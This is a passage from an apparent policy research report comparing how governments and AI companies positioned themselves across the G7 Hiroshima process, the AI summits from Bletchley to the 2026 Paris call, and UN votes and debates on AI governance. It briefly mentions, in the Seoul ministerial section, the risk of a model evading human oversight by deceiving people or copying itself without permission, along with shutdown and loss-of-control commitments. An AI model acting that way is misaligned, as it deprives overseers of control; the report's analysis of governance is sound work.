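Japan set up the Hiroshima Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process. By August 2026 it included 69 countries and the EU, 春夏冬 reported. Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. Its members include countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil. The OECD supports company reporting through this partnership.

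Friends Group members endorse the spirit of the process but take on no duty to make companies report. Organisations from 11 countries have filed a report under either version, so at least 58 of the group's 69 countries have no organisation that has filed one. This matches the prediction for renters, the countries that buy their AI from abroad. Joining requires almost nothing of them, and Japan offers cooperation on AI in return, so their membership is not evidence that they are worried about frontier AI.

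The ease of joining does not explain which countries join, though. More than 100 UN members have stayed out, and almost none of them has a frontier lab to protect. Ties with Japan, or a foreign ministry with too few staff to follow another process, may matter more. A list of the governments that declined Japan's invitation would help to separate these reasons. Attendance would also be a better measure than membership, since *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that only a few states take part continuously in the main international work on AI.

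### Strictness scores

| Text | Score | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | 1 | Voluntary principles |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | 1 | Voluntary actions, including incident reporting |
| Paris ministers' declaration, May 2026 | 1 | Support for voluntary company reports |
| Evian leaders' statement, June 2026 | 1 | Further talks and information sharing |
| French chair's statement, October 2026 | 1, leaning towards 2 | A common approach to sharing information on incidents |

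The code covers incident reporting, which belongs to step 2, but it stays at step 1 because participation is voluntary for companies. The chair's statement is evidence of France's position and should not count as separate evidence of the other members' positions.

Signing any of the other four texts gives a signatory a score between 1 and 4, a range too wide to distinguish the EU, which has a binding law, from the United States, which accepted the Evian text in June and scored 0 at the Security Council in September. The American scores suggest that the United States objects less to talks among a few rich democracies than to talks at the UN. It takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Another signature on a voluntary text will be weaker evidence of its position than whether it sets up the high-level group that France listed as an option, and whether it lets that group handle incident reports.

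## Positions at the AI summits, from Bletchley to the Paris call

At the AI summits, unlike in the G7, a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it without stopping the others. Governments have agreed on five main texts since November 2023, each signed by between nine and 87 countries. The United States and China have each signed some but not others.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the EU backed the first text, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They resolved to study these risks together and to develop national policies, which they accepted might differ. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration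 required no action by a particular date, so it scores 1 for strictness. The United States and China joined, as did every other country profiled earlier except Taiwan.

A smaller group discussed safety testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies. It omits China, but also the Netherlands, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Because the membership did not change, it probably reflects whom the hosts invited rather than who objected to testing.

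Ministers from a larger group met in Seoul the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 governments and the EU went further than at Bletchley. They recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models built in their countries. They also planned to identify risk thresholds, the points at which a model would pose severe risks without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. One danger they named was a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

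Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported this as a commitment to shared limits, but the ministers had only promised to work on them. Their statement scores 1, leaning towards 2.

Brazil, China and Ireland backed the Bletchley text but are not on the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. Ireland's absence means little because the EU signed. China was the only large holder of compute to drop out, and it did so as the text became more specific about evaluating models. The United States stayed, although most of the models that outsiders would evaluate were American.

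### The refusals in Paris in 2025

France gave the third summit a much broader agenda. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments promised to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, and make the technology sustainable. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. They did little more on frontier models than praise the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. The statement contains none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. It scores 1 and requires less on safety than the Seoul text.

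The original list of signatories from the AI Action Summit (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. It includes China, Japan, South Korea, the UAE and all 27 EU members, among them the Netherlands. Four days before the summit opened, the EU members' delegations had voted unanimously for the EU to endorse the text, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), so their signatures are not 27 independent pieces of evidence.

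The United States and Britain refused to sign, but gave very different reasons. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard described them as home to two of the world's three largest AI industries. Because their reasons differed, the refusals may be weaker evidence that holdings matter than they seem.

The United States had published no explanation for its refusal to sign the summit declaration when HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* appeared, so the best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and wanted governments to put growth ahead of safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Computer Weekly reported that he objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies"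 and said AI must stay free of ideological bias. The Strategist's *Trump's AI strategy puts the Indo-Pacific at a crossroads* (2025) adds that he wanted the United States to dominate the whole chain, from semiconductors to applications.

Few officials have linked AI policy to their country's holdings in the compute supply chain as openly as Vance did. But he also told governments to stop "handwringing" about safety, which suggests that he thought the danger was small. Because he spoke at the summit where his government refused to sign the joint statement, the speech is not independent evidence of what the US government believed about the risk.

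Neither explanation fits the refusal well, because the statement, like the G7's voluntary texts, would have placed almost no burden on American labs. Washington may have expected stricter rules to follow. It may also have disliked parts of the text that had little to do with frontier safety, such as those on market concentration and the UN.

A British government spokesman said the country agreed with much of the Paris statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (City AM, *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*). The statement never mentions national security, so that complaint had some basis. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, HCAMag reported. Downing Street also said it would join only initiatives in the national interest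 (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*).

Britain's explanation is no reason to lower its strictness score. However, Britain did not apply its objection consistently. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less on global governance and also does not mention national security.

### Who endorsed the New Delhi text

India announced that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A slightly later official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026), published by an Indian embassy, has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The total later reached 91.

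The list includes the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, so several pairs of enemies endorsed the same text. All the profiled countries except Taiwan are on it.

The declaration's wording helps explain why they could all agree. Governments "take note" of seven initiatives and guidance documents, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". Its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The declaration contains nothing on frontier models, loss of control or incident reporting. It scores 1 only because the scale has no step between rejecting the process and accepting voluntary principles.

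India's IT minister said everybody had accepted the principle of democratising AI resources, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The signatories agreed that access matters and acknowledged a non-binding charter, but none promised to supply chips, money or models. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also found the summit stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

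But about 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, so roughly a quarter of them did not endorse the declaration at first. Seven countries that had signed in Paris are missing from the embassy's list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. None of them has a frontier lab or a supply-chain chokepoint to protect. Missed deadlines or small delegations are more likely reasons than opposition to such a mild text.

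The number of signatures also depends on how many countries were invited. Every country represented at Bletchley backed the declaration, but Britain had invited only 28, including itself. The list from India's New Delhi summit is three times as long, although a smaller share of the guests signed. Dividing the number of signatories by the number of governments that had a real chance to sign therefore gives a better comparison. Even a high share is uninformative if signing commits a government to nothing. Countries with very different holdings and beliefs all signed in New Delhi, so that list can't be used to tell whether either predicts a government's position.

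### What the Paris call contains

The fifth text came from a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, outside the regular series of summits. About 50 people took part, including political leaders, researchers and the heads of several AI companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first six states to sign. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

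Unlike the four earlier texts, the call has companies as signatories alongside governments, and some of its promises apply only to developers.

| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | A shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and methods | No deadline; it will build on existing frameworks |
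| Published findings | Evaluation results in a standard format, and a public repository | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Independent assessment | Evaluation by competent third parties, overseen by national authorities | Developers will support it "where appropriate" |
| Developers' responsibility | Disclosure of models' capabilities and known risks, and a means of shutting models down, even during training | Shutdown covers only operations within the developer's control |
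| Liability | Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | No agreed rule on who pays |
| Incidents | Sharing of information on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and safe channels for whistleblowers | Whether a new mechanism "would help" |

Step 2 of the strictness score requires common standards and incident reporting. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", which resembles step 3, but each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards. A government with no testing law could sign without passing one. The call therefore scores 2, leaning towards 3.

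Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the text weak because it set no shared limits on risk. The call contains no thresholds, more than two years after ministers in Seoul agreed to identify them.

The published copies also differ by one word. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits it. Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft, or the word may have been contentious. The difference does not affect the score, since no version specifies who would verify anything.

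Japan and Britain each had a recent agreement with one of the call's first signatories. In April, Prime Minister Takaichi and President Macron agreed to deepen cooperation on the risks of AI models, and Macron supported Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier models and explore joint evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). These agreements made it easier for both countries to sign, since they had already accepted part of what the call involves. Each may also have wanted to please its partner.

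### American labs sign without their government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris call. The US government did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta also did not sign.

The companies' signatures help separate the two losses in the material-stakes model: the cost of complying and the lead or leverage a government gives up. If three of the largest American AI companies accept outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms, complying with this text would probably cost them little. Washington is then more likely to be staying out because it might lose leverage, thinks the danger is low, or dislikes the forum. Whether American labs oppose a rule is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the White House will refuse it.

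The companies' signatures are limited evidence. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a lab that already lets outsiders test its models might have to change very little. Signing also improves a company's reputation and may give it influence over the technical standards. For an American lab, American authorities would set the safety standards, so the promise of strict compliance adds nothing if they set none.

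American industry is also less united than it was. Ten companies joined the safety-testing discussions at Bletchley, and only four of them signed the Paris call: Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Google, which develops some of the leading models, was at Bletchley but has not signed. It may expect higher costs, or it may be waiting for its government.

Companies from countries other than the United States also signed without their governments. The German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn both signed, but neither Germany nor Italy is on the list of states.

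Washington is open to some exchange of information about AI incidents. Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, Bessent had proposed a system for alerting China to incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Chip export controls were not part of those talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US government was willing to share warnings with its main rival but did not join nine governments, most of them allies, in promising something similar. This suggests that it cares more about who sets the rules than about incident reporting, and that it prefers bilateral deals in which it keeps control of chip exports.

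### Do stricter texts drive large holders away?

The third column of the table counts how many of the 13 profiled countries signed each text. It leaves out Taiwan, which signed none.

| Text | Strictness | Of the 13 | All signatories | Large holders missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1 | 13 | 28 countries, EU | None |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1, leaning towards 2 | 12 | 27 countries, EU | China |
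| Paris, February 2025 | 1 | 11 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 1 | 13 | 87 countries, EU, one UN agency | None |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 2, leaning towards 3 | 5 | 9 countries | United States, China, South Korea |

The United States endorsed the Seoul statement but refused the weaker Paris statement of 2025, so strictness alone does not drive large holders away. A change of administration came between the two, but the same administration refused the Paris statement and then endorsed the New Delhi one within about a year. Both of those texts score 1 for strictness, and America's holdings were much the same, so neither strictness nor holdings can explain the different decisions.

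The wording of the two texts offers a better clue.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Avoid "market concentration" | Not mentioned |
| International rules | Support for a UN panel and dialogue | Respect for national sovereignty |
| Risks to information | Continued work on "information integrity" | Not mentioned |
| Rights | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Not mentioned |
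| Access | Reduce digital divides | More affordable AI resources |
| Energy | Make AI sustainable | Develop energy-efficient systems |

Washington accepted the New Delhi text with its passages on access and energy, so a general aim of spreading AI's benefits was not enough to make it refuse. The New Delhi text omits the subjects closer to Vance's complaints: international governance, limits on big companies and official concern about false information. The Paris passage on market concentration directly concerns American holdings, because the largest cloud companies and most of the frontier labs are American, but the passage on gender equality does not. The refusal in Paris may therefore have had both material and ideological causes.

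This comparison uses only two texts, from one summit hosted by India and another by France. The United States may have had reasons other than the wording to cooperate with India.

China, by contrast, backed the Bletchley declaration and the two broad texts of 2025 and 2026, but its name is missing from the Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris call, which deal more closely with how to evaluate frontier models. This fits the prediction that Beijing will welcome wider access but resist outside scrutiny of its labs unless it gets relief from chip export controls. The evidence is weak without a Chinese explanation for the absences or proof that Beijing had a real chance to shape either text. China's record does count against any rule that large holders of compute stay out of the same texts, since in 2025 it signed the statement that the United States refused.

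The Paris call is the only one of the five texts that clearly reaches step 2. The United States and China, the two countries that host the leading labs, are both missing from it, as a simple version of the holdings explanation predicts. However, eight of the 13 profiled countries are missing, and a random draw of eight would include both the United States and China about 36% of the time (8/13 × 7/12).

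The other six are Germany, India, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Their holdings range from two of the world's three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory to almost nothing. The UAE's foreign minister had signed the stricter September call, so strictness probably didn't keep the UAE out. France hosted the Paris meeting but had not signed the September call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, even though the Paris call cites the earlier one as groundwork. The Paris call is still open to new signatories, and some of the missing governments may not have decided yet.

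## Votes and speeches at the United Nations

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its new scientific panel on AI. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The remaining 72 members did not vote.

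Some of these choices had little to do with AI. Ukraine supported the panel and had joined an EU statement welcoming it, but it abstained because one of the experts was a Russian nominee who, its delegate said, had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Some of the 72 may have been unable to vote, because a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote. Others may have been absent.

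Not voting was certainly not always a sign of hostility. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 mostly developing countries, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The bloc supported the panel, but at least 15 of its members did not vote. That minimum assumes that all 117 votes in favour came from the 132 members other than Paraguay and Tunisia.

### Why the United States objected

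The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the same of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a related forum for governments. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

These arguments are about sovereignty and material stakes. In the UN's account, she expressed no view on how dangerous AI is, so the vote is not evidence of what the United States believes about AI risk.

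However, the panel poses very little threat. It reviews existing research once a year and cannot regulate anybody. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in the panel's first report. In terms of the material-stakes model, the United States lost nothing by complying with the decision and gave up almost no leverage. It may have feared that stricter measures would follow, or it may object to most new work at the UN.

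There is some evidence that the United States objects to UN work more generally. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States asked for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against, complaining that such work distracted the UN from peace and security, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, it used much the same argument against the AI panel.

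The American delegation could also have asked for a vote on the AI resolution in August, but it didn't. This was not a reliable sign of support, because in February its delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted". That wording suggests the choice of experts may have been part of the problem.

### From consensus to a divided vote

Two years earlier, the United States had led the Assembly's work on AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which promoted safe and trustworthy systems. In July, China sponsored another on capacity-building, meaning the training, equipment and money that help poorer countries use and govern AI. In that resolution, China also called for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls.

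China and the United States supported each other's AI resolutions, so other governments did not have to take sides. China still promotes capacity-building through a Group of Friends at the UN. In May, Ambassador Fu Cong told the group's members that global governance of AI must keep pace with the times (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

| Decision | Main sponsor | Result |
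|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | No vote |
| AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China | No vote |
| Creation of the panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | Negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica | No vote |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | UN Secretary-General | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| AI governance, November 2026 (committee stage) | Russia | 79 for, 57 against, 42 abstentions |

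The last vote took place in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft has 13 points and does not cover military uses. Under one point, governments would respect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western countries of trying to stop the draft. He attributed its success to countries that want a digital future without "diktat" from a few states and corporations.

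Possession of AI accelerators cannot explain all 57 votes against Russia's draft. The 2025 Oxford census found accelerators in the public cloud regions of only 33 countries, so at least 24 of those votes came from countries where it found none. Hostility to Russia over its war in Ukraine is a more likely reason, although some governments may have disliked particular points or seen no need for another text.

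Votes on AI at the UN therefore partly reflect countries' views of whoever proposed the text. The full Assembly is due to consider Russia's draft in December. A vote against it would not justify a score of 0 for strictness unless the government explains that it rejects international talks on AI.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts nearly 170 states. By either count, many more governments attended than at any of the AI summits.

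The clearest disagreement was over priorities. The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the session, published an 18-page summary in September. It mostly describes common ground, such as the need to narrow the gap in access to AI, invest in computing power and skills, and protect human rights. Protecting children was another prominent theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Governments with very different amounts of computing power can easily agree on protecting children, because it threatens nobody's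 lead in AI. The summary also identifies gaps to close at the next session, in May 2027. The Center points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

Governments' statements differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and it lists Japan and Türkiye on the same side as the group. Countries' places in the supply chain do not explain this split. Japan supplies essential materials and equipment to the world's chipmakers, while Türkiye controls nothing comparable. Uruguay has very little of the supply chain, yet it agreed with the EU.

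A bloc's shared position can hide differences among its members. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in New York in February, but in Geneva it raised a subject that the group's statement left out. The group includes mineral exporters, renters, and compute hosts such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. They can agree on wider access more easily than on what rules should require.

The group's own position has been consistent. When the Assembly created the panel in 2025, Iraq's delegate said on the group's behalf that developing countries must be fully included in shaping AI governance. He called for "robust capacity-building" and said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities. In February 2026 Uruguay, also speaking for the group, called for comprehensive international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. On this evidence the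 group scores 1 for strictness, wants all states to set the rules and asks for assistance. A scorer who applies these positions to individual members should mark them as borrowed.

American officials attended the Dialogue despite having called it an overreach. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom and stressed the need for independent science. Attendance is weak evidence of support, because a government can promote its views at a forum it objects to.

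### The permanent members at the Security Council

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France held the presidency and had to justify bringing the subject to a body responsible for peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields more widely available.

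The table scores the positions the five permanent members took at the meeting. A dash means there is no clear evidence on that part of a member's stance.

| Country | What its representative wanted | Strictness | Who sets the rules | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Common rules under the UN, stronger oversight of safeguards, a global mechanism | 1, leaning towards 2 | All states | – |
| Britain | Transparent companies, better protection against incidents, a single set of global standards | 1, leaning towards 2 | Chosen states, through the G20 | – |
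| China | Better regulation and emergency response, aligned technical standards, a global framework | 1, leaning towards 2 | All states | Open |
| Russia | Human control of AI, with each state choosing the controls | 1 | Each state | – |
| United States | No pause and no global governance | 0 | Each state | Chosen partners |

France, Britain and China all wanted common rules or standards. None of them clearly asked for a shared system for reporting incidents, which step 2 also requires. They received the same score but differed greatly over who should set the rules and who should get the technology.

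China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries have the right to choose AI products and services freely. He criticised "small circles" that exclude others and force countries to take sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He argued that such blocs would split technical standards and produce incompatible systems, endangering global security. He also encouraged open-source AI and wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance.

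This is close to what one would expect from China's holdings. However, Fu presented restrictions on technology as a safety problem in themselves, so it is hard to tell a concern about risk from a complaint about export controls. In Xinhua's account, he neither offered nor refused inspections of Chinese data centres, so the prediction that Beijing would resist them remains untested.

Russia's position is harder to explain by its holdings. It has no leading frontier lab, and sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips, so strict testing would burden it less than the other four permanent members. Under the model, it should therefore be among the most willing to accept rules. Shang and Tan reported that its delegate instead wanted states to choose their own controls and accepted only consensus-based talks between governments.

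Russia's mission also objected to the forum. It warned that the Western countries on the Council could use their majority to impose a self-interested approach to AI on everyone else, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia could veto any such decision, so it cannot have feared being bound by one. It may instead have objected to giving Western governments a prominent platform. Two months later, Russia took its own draft to the Assembly, where it has no veto but can win a majority.

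The United States also has a veto in the Council. In February it had objected to the panel by urging the UN to return to peace and security. That objection could not apply to the Council, whose job is peace and security, but the United States rejected global governance of AI there too. Its argument about the UN's mandate therefore explains only part of its position, and forecasts should assume that moving AI to a more suitable UN body will not win American support.

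Britain must also deal with American opposition. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his first UN speech, the night before the Council meeting, to promote global AI rules through the G20. President Trump rejects such rules, but Burnham also announced that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. Britain therefore wants common standards while working more closely with the government most opposed to them, which may be one reason it favours the G20 over a new UN institution.

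At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of the American lab Anthropic, asked for more than any permanent member did. He proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, as well as narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Xinhua reported. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents do. Like the American labs' signatures on the Paris call, these proposals make the cost of complying a less convincing explanation for Washington's refusal.

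### The General Assembly speeches

Leaders addressed the General Assembly in the same week. Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments outside China and the Western AI powers said about AI. The table sorts ten of these speeches by what each speaker's country holds in the compute supply chain, starting with the chokepoint suppliers.

| Country | Holdings | Main message on AI | Strictness | Who sets the rules | Access |
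|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Two of three memory suppliers | A global hub, so that no country misses AI's basic benefits | – | – | Assistance |
| Japan | Wafers, equipment, one essential material | The Hiroshima process, and a summit in Japan | 1 | Chosen states | – |
| India | Some compute, much more planned | Each nation's right to develop its own models | – | Each state | Assistance |
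| South Africa | Minerals, some compute | An African role in setting the rules | 1 | All states | Assistance |
| DR Congo | Cobalt | A fund for capacity-building | 1 | All states | Assistance |
| Türkiye | No chokepoint or leading lab | A UN convention on AI | 1 | All states | – |
| Barbados | Almost none | Rules that every state has helped to shape | 1 | All states | – |
| Bangladesh | Almost none | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | – | – | Assistance |
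| Nigeria | Almost none | No surrender to "paranoia" | – | – | – |
| Argentina | Almost none | No pre-emptive regulation | 0 or 1 | – | – |

It is unclear how strict Argentina wants international AI rules to be, because President Javier Milei mainly described his own country's approach. He promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents, and tax incentives. He also argued that government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. This suggests he would oppose strict international rules, but not that he rejects all talks.

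The two mineral exporters came closest to the model's prediction that they would side with the renters and ask for investment in refining. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked AI rules to Africa's minerals and wanted more of them processed on the continent. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, mentioned cobalt and supported the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund to help countries build AI capacity.

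This supports the model only modestly. South Africa wanted to process more of its own minerals long before anyone negotiated over frontier AI, so Lamola may have added AI to an existing demand. Minerals gave both governments a reason to claim a part in the industry, but neither threatened to withhold them. A better test would be whether either country accepts or refuses an AI agreement based on what the agreement offers for refining.

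India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke about what his country hopes to build. A government that expects to develop its own AI systems already has reason to protect its freedom to do so. A profile of current holdings leaves out such plans, so including announced projects would improve the model. But an analyst would have to add them for every country before scoring its position, and discount those that may never be finished.

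South Korea's speech was less typical of a chokepoint supplier. President Lee Jae Myung proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people would benefit from AI in healthcare, social security and other areas. The model predicted that South Korea would support testing and seek a role in verification, but neither appears in the summary of his speech. The proposal may serve South Korea's interests in a way that the model's predictions about testing don't capture, because wider use of AI would increase demand for Korean memory chips.

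### Do countries with little compute ask for access before safety?

People usually describe the UN debate as one in which rich countries worry about AI's dangers and poor ones want the technology. The last seven countries in the table and Pakistan provide a rough test of this description. None of them has a leading AI lab or supplies an essential part of the chipmaking chain.

Only Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo clearly put access to AI first. South Africa and Barbados put more emphasis on having a say in the rules, and Türkiye wanted a common legal framework. Pakistan asked for both human control and open access. Nigeria and Argentina resisted caution about AI, and neither asked for help getting the technology in the quoted parts of their speeches.

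None of the eight made mandatory testing or incident reporting its main demand, so the claim is right that safety rules were not their priority. But access was not always their priority either. Several wanted influence over rules that others might otherwise write for them, which also fits the material-stakes model.

Nigeria and Argentina are the clearest exceptions. Both are renters, so under the model they should favour rules. Their leaders' beliefs about risk fit the two speeches better than the model does, since both leaders portrayed fear of AI or control over it as the greater problem. But these beliefs are inferred from the same speeches as the positions, so they are not independent evidence. Argentina's closeness to Washington may also explain its position.

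There are exceptions in the other direction too. Sierra Leone has almost no AI compute, but in November it signed the Paris call, which deals mainly with evaluating frontier models. China and South Korea have large compute holdings, but both emphasised access at the UN. A country may talk about access because it needs chips, sells them, or wants support from countries that need them.

The sample is too small and selective to show how common these exceptions are. Jahangir and Hendrix chose short quotations from a much larger debate, and journalists tend to choose striking ones. Their collection also leaves out most of the rich countries, so it cannot show whether poor countries emphasised access more than rich ones did.

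The ranking from the Geneva consultations draws on far more evidence, but it combines the answers of all governments. Countries that rent compute outnumber large holders at the UN, so the renters' answers could have put capacity-building at the top of the ranking even if the large holders preferred safety. To check this, researchers would need to compare submissions from governments that have AI data centres with submissions from those that don't.

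Those submissions could also measure risk beliefs better than the September speeches, because governments wrote them before the call for mandatory testing appeared. A researcher could use them to check whether the renters most worried about risk were more likely to support strict rules.

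## A worked test: who signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

The UN speeches are hard to compare because each government chose its own subject. The call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026 is better suited to a statistical test, because every government that joined signed the same text. The call scores 3 for strictness, higher than anything the G7 or the AI summits have agreed.

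### What the call asks for

The call asks companies to write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Finally, it asks UN members to build on existing bodies and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not specify the thresholds or who would make the testing mandatory.

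The leaders urged binding safety measures, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. But the call itself is not binding, and a government could sign it without passing a law.

The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Nordic and Baltic countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
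- the rest of Europe: Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- the Middle East and Central Asia: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia and Singapore
- North America: Canada

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, gives a count of 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister signed separately.

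The organisers gave reasons that fit both explanations. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, spoke about the danger, saying that the most advanced models could pose significant security risks and must be developed at a pace that keeps them under control (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). His digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, spoke about holdings. Asked what a petition could change, he replied that there was no other solution when the research frontier lies with a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

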